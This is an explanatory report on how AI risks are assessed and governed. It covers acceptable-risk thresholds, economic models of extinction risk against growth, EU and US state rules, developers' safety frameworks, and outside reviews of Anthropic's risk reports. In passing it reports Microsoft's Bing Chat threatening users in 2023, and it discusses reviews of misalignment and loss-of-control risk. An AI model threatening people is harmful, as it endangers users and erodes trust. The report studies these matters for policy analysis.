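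A requirement of zero probability is also stricter than what other industries achieve. Aircraft rules ensure that a plane can climb with one failed engine, not that it will never crash. Taken literally, a limit of zero would rule out every highly capable model. A more workable rule would name the outcome and require the developer to present strong evidence that its model can't contribute to it. In the cyber example, neither 1 in 10,000 nor 1 in 100,000 would be low enough, so the dispute over the two figures would no longer matter. If the catastrophe was never a real possibility, the rule would cost up to $20 million a year in lost benefits.

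### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of extinction a society might rationally accept. In his simple model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and brings a 1% chance that everybody dies. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

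Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

growth rate ÷ yearly risk ≥ value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. For the average American, the right side is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. Since the left side is larger, society should start the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from buying more, so the right side rises. Society should stop the AI when the right side reaches 10. If the risk is 2% a year instead, the left side is 5, which is below the right side from the beginning, and society should never start.

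The stopping point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones first assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, however rich they already are. The right side then reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much. The chance of surviving that long is:

e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 67%

Under this assumption, a rational society would accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the answer changes completely:

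| Extra consumption loses its value | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Faster | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| Faster still | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

In the last two rows, well-being has a ceiling. In the middle row, the average American's well-being is 6 on the model's scale, and even infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. A single gamble for infinite wealth would therefore be worth at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

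Longer lives change the answer because they don't lose their value in this way. Somebody with ten houses gains little from an eleventh, but an extra year of life may be worth as much as the year before it. Suppose people expect to live 40 more years, and AI medicine would raise that to 50. Counting only people alive today, and treating all years as equally valuable, they would break even at a 20% chance of immediate death:

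0.80 × 50 = 40 years

Jones finds that if AI reduces death rates, large existential risks can be acceptable even when extra consumption loses its value quickly.

Moving from a 1% to a 2% yearly risk changes the answer from 40 years to none, so these results don't settle whether society should go ahead. They also show that people with the same estimate of the risk can reasonably disagree, depending on how much they value greater wealth and whether they expect AI to extend lives. The answer also depends on the available options, and an online extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option to pause. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, pausing turned out to be best in some cases.

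Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. The best amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works:

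spending on safety ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

With cautious figures, this gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. The effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1% more on safety reduces the risk by 0.01% of its level, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. In most of the scenarios Jones examined, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income on safety each year, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

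For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much spending reduces the risk. People knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars of AI research would improve safety.

### What a total in dollars hides

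The $20 million net gain in the cyber example could combine a $30 million gain for large companies that can afford AI security tools with a $10 million loss for small ones that can't. The winners could compensate the losers and still gain, but the calculation doesn't require them to. Jones's model has a similar problem. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they would accept a larger risk than rich people would, and an average hides this disagreement. Some regulators address fairness directly. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

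A total also doesn't distinguish reversible losses from irreversible ones. A developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld, but it can't recall weights it wrongly published. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger safety margins for irreversible harm.

Waiting is especially valuable when people can use the time to learn something. Suppose the developer in the cyber example considers both probabilities equally likely, and a year of research would show which is right. It could then release the model only if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. Before the research, the expected value of this plan is:

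(0.5 × $0) + (0.5 × $10 million) = $5 million for each later year

Releasing the model immediately has an expected value of −$35 million a year. But if the developer still can't distinguish between the probabilities after the research, it will face the same decision a year later.

The figure of $10 million per death prevented reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $10 million. Choices about such small risks are also a doubtful guide to the value of preventing human extinction.

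Damage to fundamental rights is even harder to weigh against benefits. If every harm is given a monetary value, enough small conveniences can outweigh the surveillance of a whole population. Caputo and colleagues consider such damage inherently difficult to quantify. They suggest that assessors describe representative scenarios and place a harm in the highest tier if it appears fully, or in a lower tier if it appears partially. But the trade-off remains even when no one sets a monetary value. For example, a government that rejects a $50 million safety measure expected to save one life has implicitly valued that life at less than $50 million.

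Future people can't vote or pay for their own protection. Jones's main calculation of safety spending gives them no weight, and including them would raise the result. Shulman and Thornley warn against relying too heavily on future people's interests. If followed fully, the argument from the enormous number of possible future people would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policies on that argument and don't need it to justify more prevention. Their reasoning is convincing for safety spending, which protects both present and future people, but less helpful when the two groups' interests conflict, as when living people accept a risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

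### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers often have to choose a rule before they have good evidence about the risk, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. They may restrict something harmless if they act early, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late to prevent the damage.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect arguments for waiting to regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, arguing that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants to understand how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems before adding new rules. A group of 17 researchers takes a more moderate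 position, demanding strong evidence only for policies that would be hard to reverse.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a disaster without precedent leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. Nine successes may feel reassuring, but a shuttle with a 28% chance of failure on each flight would achieve them about 5% of the time:

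(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, and a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because they help produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues consider the burden small, since the leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. They acknowledge that the information might later lead to stricter rules, but argue that a democratic society shouldn't be protected from learning about the products it uses.

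Incident reporting works well for harms that build up gradually or begin with small incidents, such as fraud or emotional dependence. It works less well for a sudden catastrophe, because the report comes only after the harm. If-then commitments are meant to fill that gap, but they depend on tests that detect a dangerous capability in time. For the most severe harms, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends erring on the side of safety and setting limits before the harm occurs. Regulators can later lift a limit that proves unnecessary, but people will still have missed out on benefits in the meantime.

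## What laws and company policies ask assessors to show

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to require developers to assess the risks of their most capable models and report what they find. The rules differ in how far an assessment has to go beyond testing the model.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate "systemic risks" (severe harms that can spread widely), according to Mougan and colleagues. The Act as adopted allowed the European Commission to start enforcing this requirement in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025.

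California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. NIST, the American standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

| Rule | Model | System | Society | Benefits |
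|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Test for dangerous capabilities and set measurable risk tiers | Match tests to the expected use, and monitor after release | Estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Describe safeguards, including for internal use | Only catastrophes from a single incident | Not required |
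| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Not required |
| NIST framework | Test accuracy, reliability and security | Test in conditions similar to real use | Consider effects on individuals, groups and society | Document their likelihood and size |

### The European Code and the "state of the art"

The EU Code comes closest to requiring an estimate of harm. Developers who sign it agree to model each systemic risk, test their AI for the relevant abilities, and then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must send a report on this work to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market.

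However, a developer could estimate the harm in its report and still base the release on a capability test. Developers also have to define risk tiers, which they use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The passage of the Code that METR quotes requires these tiers to describe capabilities, but makes including risk estimates optional.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for developers to use "at least the state of the art" in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the term for risk modelling and that experts disagree about its meaning. It could mean the best current practice at leading companies, which would let those companies set their own standard. It could also mean the most advanced published research, in which case developers would need something like SaferAI's simulations,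 which nobody has yet checked against actual losses. Until the AI Office settles the question, two developers could reach very different estimates of the same risk and both claim to comply.

The Code also covers fewer effects on society than its term "systemic risk" suggests. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, but the required list does not include emotional dependence or the loss of entry-level jobs.

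### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

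This definition specifies how bad the harm must be, but describes the required likelihood only as "material". The law gives no number, so one developer could decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident is material and another that it isn't.

The words "single incident" exclude harms that build up from many small cases. If criminals used AI to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the limit. SB 53 also sets its own baseline by leaving out information that people can find in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't avoid responsibility simply because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

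California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework. The law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it's also unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards, so the fines may encourage vague promises.

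New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the governor's amendments brought the law close to California's. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

### Where benefits count

NIST's framework is the only one of the four that covers benefits as well as harms. Under it, organisations should document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, "both potentially beneficial and harmful", using evidence such as past uses, incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The organisations should then decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it.

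The framework covers AI systems of every kind, so a hospital could use it for a tool that analyses mammograms. But it doesn't explain how to weigh a benefit against a harm, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An organisation could follow every step and still release a system most people would consider too dangerous.

### Four company frameworks

The leading developers' own policies are more detailed than the laws, particularly about capabilities.

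| Developer | Capability | Harm | Baseline | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | Describes overall risk in words such as "low" | AI of 2023 for one threshold; may also compare itself with rivals | Must explain whether they justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Estimates severity and probability for those risks | Tools of 2021 for one weapons tier | No role in deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
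| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | "Expected harm" is part of its weapons threshold | A world without generative AI | No role in that threshold |
| Meta | Thresholds based on specific threat scenarios | Starts from catastrophic outcomes | What AI would "uniquely enable" | No role in its thresholds |

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

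Anthropic's policy, last revised in July 2026, gives benefits the clearest role. It requires a risk report every three to six months, which must explain whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" and cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and relies on an argument about marginal risk to continue anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

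Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "expected harm" from known misalignment is low, but without numbers, it's hard to know what "low" means. Suppose two readers agree with the report, but one takes "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and the other takes it to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and the second $100 million.

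OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It commits OpenAI to "estimate the severity and probability of harm" for three of the Code's four risks, but expresses the results as tiers that mostly describe capabilities. For example, a model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help with known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 did. The framework sets no acceptable probability of harm. For manipulation, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing the model beforehand.

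OpenAI's practice shows why developers still rely on capability thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, whereas a panel of experts estimating harm in dollars could have taken weeks. Assuming that a model has a capability that can't be ruled out is also sensible when a test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. But a threshold used this way shows when to take precautions, not how much harm remains once they are in place.

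The choice among the table's baselines can greatly change the result. In the invented cyber example, yearly harm rises by $55 million compared with a world without generative AI, which is the baseline in Google DeepMind's threshold. Under a test like Meta's, only $10 million would count if "uniquely enable" excludes what criminals could already do with the free models.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

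*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve developers' policies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a framework that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern their own decisions. The researchers published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so readers can dispute any of them.

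Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

Copying one another's best practices would help developers least with analysing and evaluating risk, where the combined best practices score only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Plans for preventing loss of control were also weak, and typically described research that the developer hoped to do. Many policies contained phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. OpenAI still uses some of this language in its newer framework, where it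 promises to estimate systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable".

The scores measure companies' written policies, not how carefully they actually manage risk. SaferAI also helped develop the framework behind the criteria, so the scores partly reflect its view of good practice. The study predates Anthropic's major policy revision of February 2026 and OpenAI's new framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. OpenAI came first because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

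The two assessments overlap because the index uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks. The index relies mainly on public information and companies' survey answers, which its graders cannot verify. Even a perfect grade for risk assessment would show little about effects on society, because none of its six indicators covers what happens to people after a model's release or whether the model benefits them. The indicators are dangerous-capability tests, how testers get the most out of a model, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

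### Who has the evidence

No single organisation could fill those gaps, because different organisations hold the necessary data. For misuse, police and intelligence agencies know most about how many attackers there are and how often they try. Developers can test how much a model helps attackers, and they have records of what the safeguards caught. Victims and insurers know the losses. Deployers, the organisations that use the AI, such as hospitals and schools, often have the best evidence on benefits and accidents.

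Some participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues proposed that developers build the first risk model and outside evaluators then check it, challenge it and add their own information. This makes sense because developers know their systems best and can bear the cost. But evaluators who have access only to the developer's data can't correct the developer's assumptions about criminals. Governments would have to share some of what they know about criminals, perhaps as ranges that don't reveal sources.

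Publishing everything could help attackers, so many participants favoured tiered disclosure. The public might see the main conclusions and the structure of a risk model, while trusted technical organisations would also see detailed scenarios and figures. Participants also discussed a "safe harbour", which would protect a company from some legal consequences if it reported a danger before it had a solution. American aviation has a related arrangement, in which companies reluctant to share safety data with the regulator can send it to NASA instead.

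The participants generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update to the assessment. An annual review might come eleven months after a key assumption has failed. To update in time, somebody has to keep a list of the assumptions and receive the data that could disprove them.

### Reviewers and what they may see

The Code requires independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot while few organisations have the necessary skills.

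Anthropic's reports on automated AI research show both the value and the limits of outside review. Its policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9, so a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the public version of the August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would multiply the measure by about 76:

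9^1.97 ≈ 76

Readers of the public version couldn't have known that the figure was so close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore learned METR's conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning.

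Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic didn't explain in the filing how much acceleration it expected or when.

Outside reviewers have still disagreed with companies. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But companies have sometimes had considerable power over what reviewers could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions,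 but this depended on Anthropic choosing not to use its power.

Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for a full external review. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic must arrange a review if the Trust asks for one, although that review may be private. It must also arrange one if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. It isn't clear that any model has triggered a compulsory review yet, because Anthropic based its November announcement on future models and doesn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

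Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. At first, auditors may have little to check except whether each company follows its own rules, so a company with weak rules could pass easily. Auditors would also have to examine the risk estimates and the evidence behind them to learn whether the risk is acceptable.

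Auditors have their own conflicts of interest, especially if the company they audit pays them and can replace them. Jackson and colleagues report the view that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. They list random assignment of evaluators among the ideas worth researching, because it would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

### When developers estimate their own benefits

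The conflict of interest is greater when a developer estimates the benefits of a model it wants to sell. Suppose a release would cause $40 million of harm and bring $30 million of benefits a year. If the developer overestimates the benefits by half, at $45 million, the release looks worthwhile. This could happen without anyone lying, because honest estimates can easily differ by that much.

Anthropic's policy provides weaker checks on the weighing of benefits against risks than on the rest of the assessment. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision, including whether the benefits justify the risks. Outside reviewers can criticise the report's reasoning, but under the policy, they are chosen for their experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They may be able to spot a weak biosecurity test but have no good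 way to judge a claim about medical research or economic growth.

Developers could instead submit their claims about benefits to people who know the field and don't profit from the release. For example, the insurance researchers who studied Waymo's crashes estimated a smaller benefit in San Francisco than Waymo did. For a general-purpose model, hospitals, schools and security teams could measure the results, and a statistical agency or university could analyse them. Deployers shouldn't do the analysis alone, because a hospital that has spent millions on an AI system also has a reason to find that it works.
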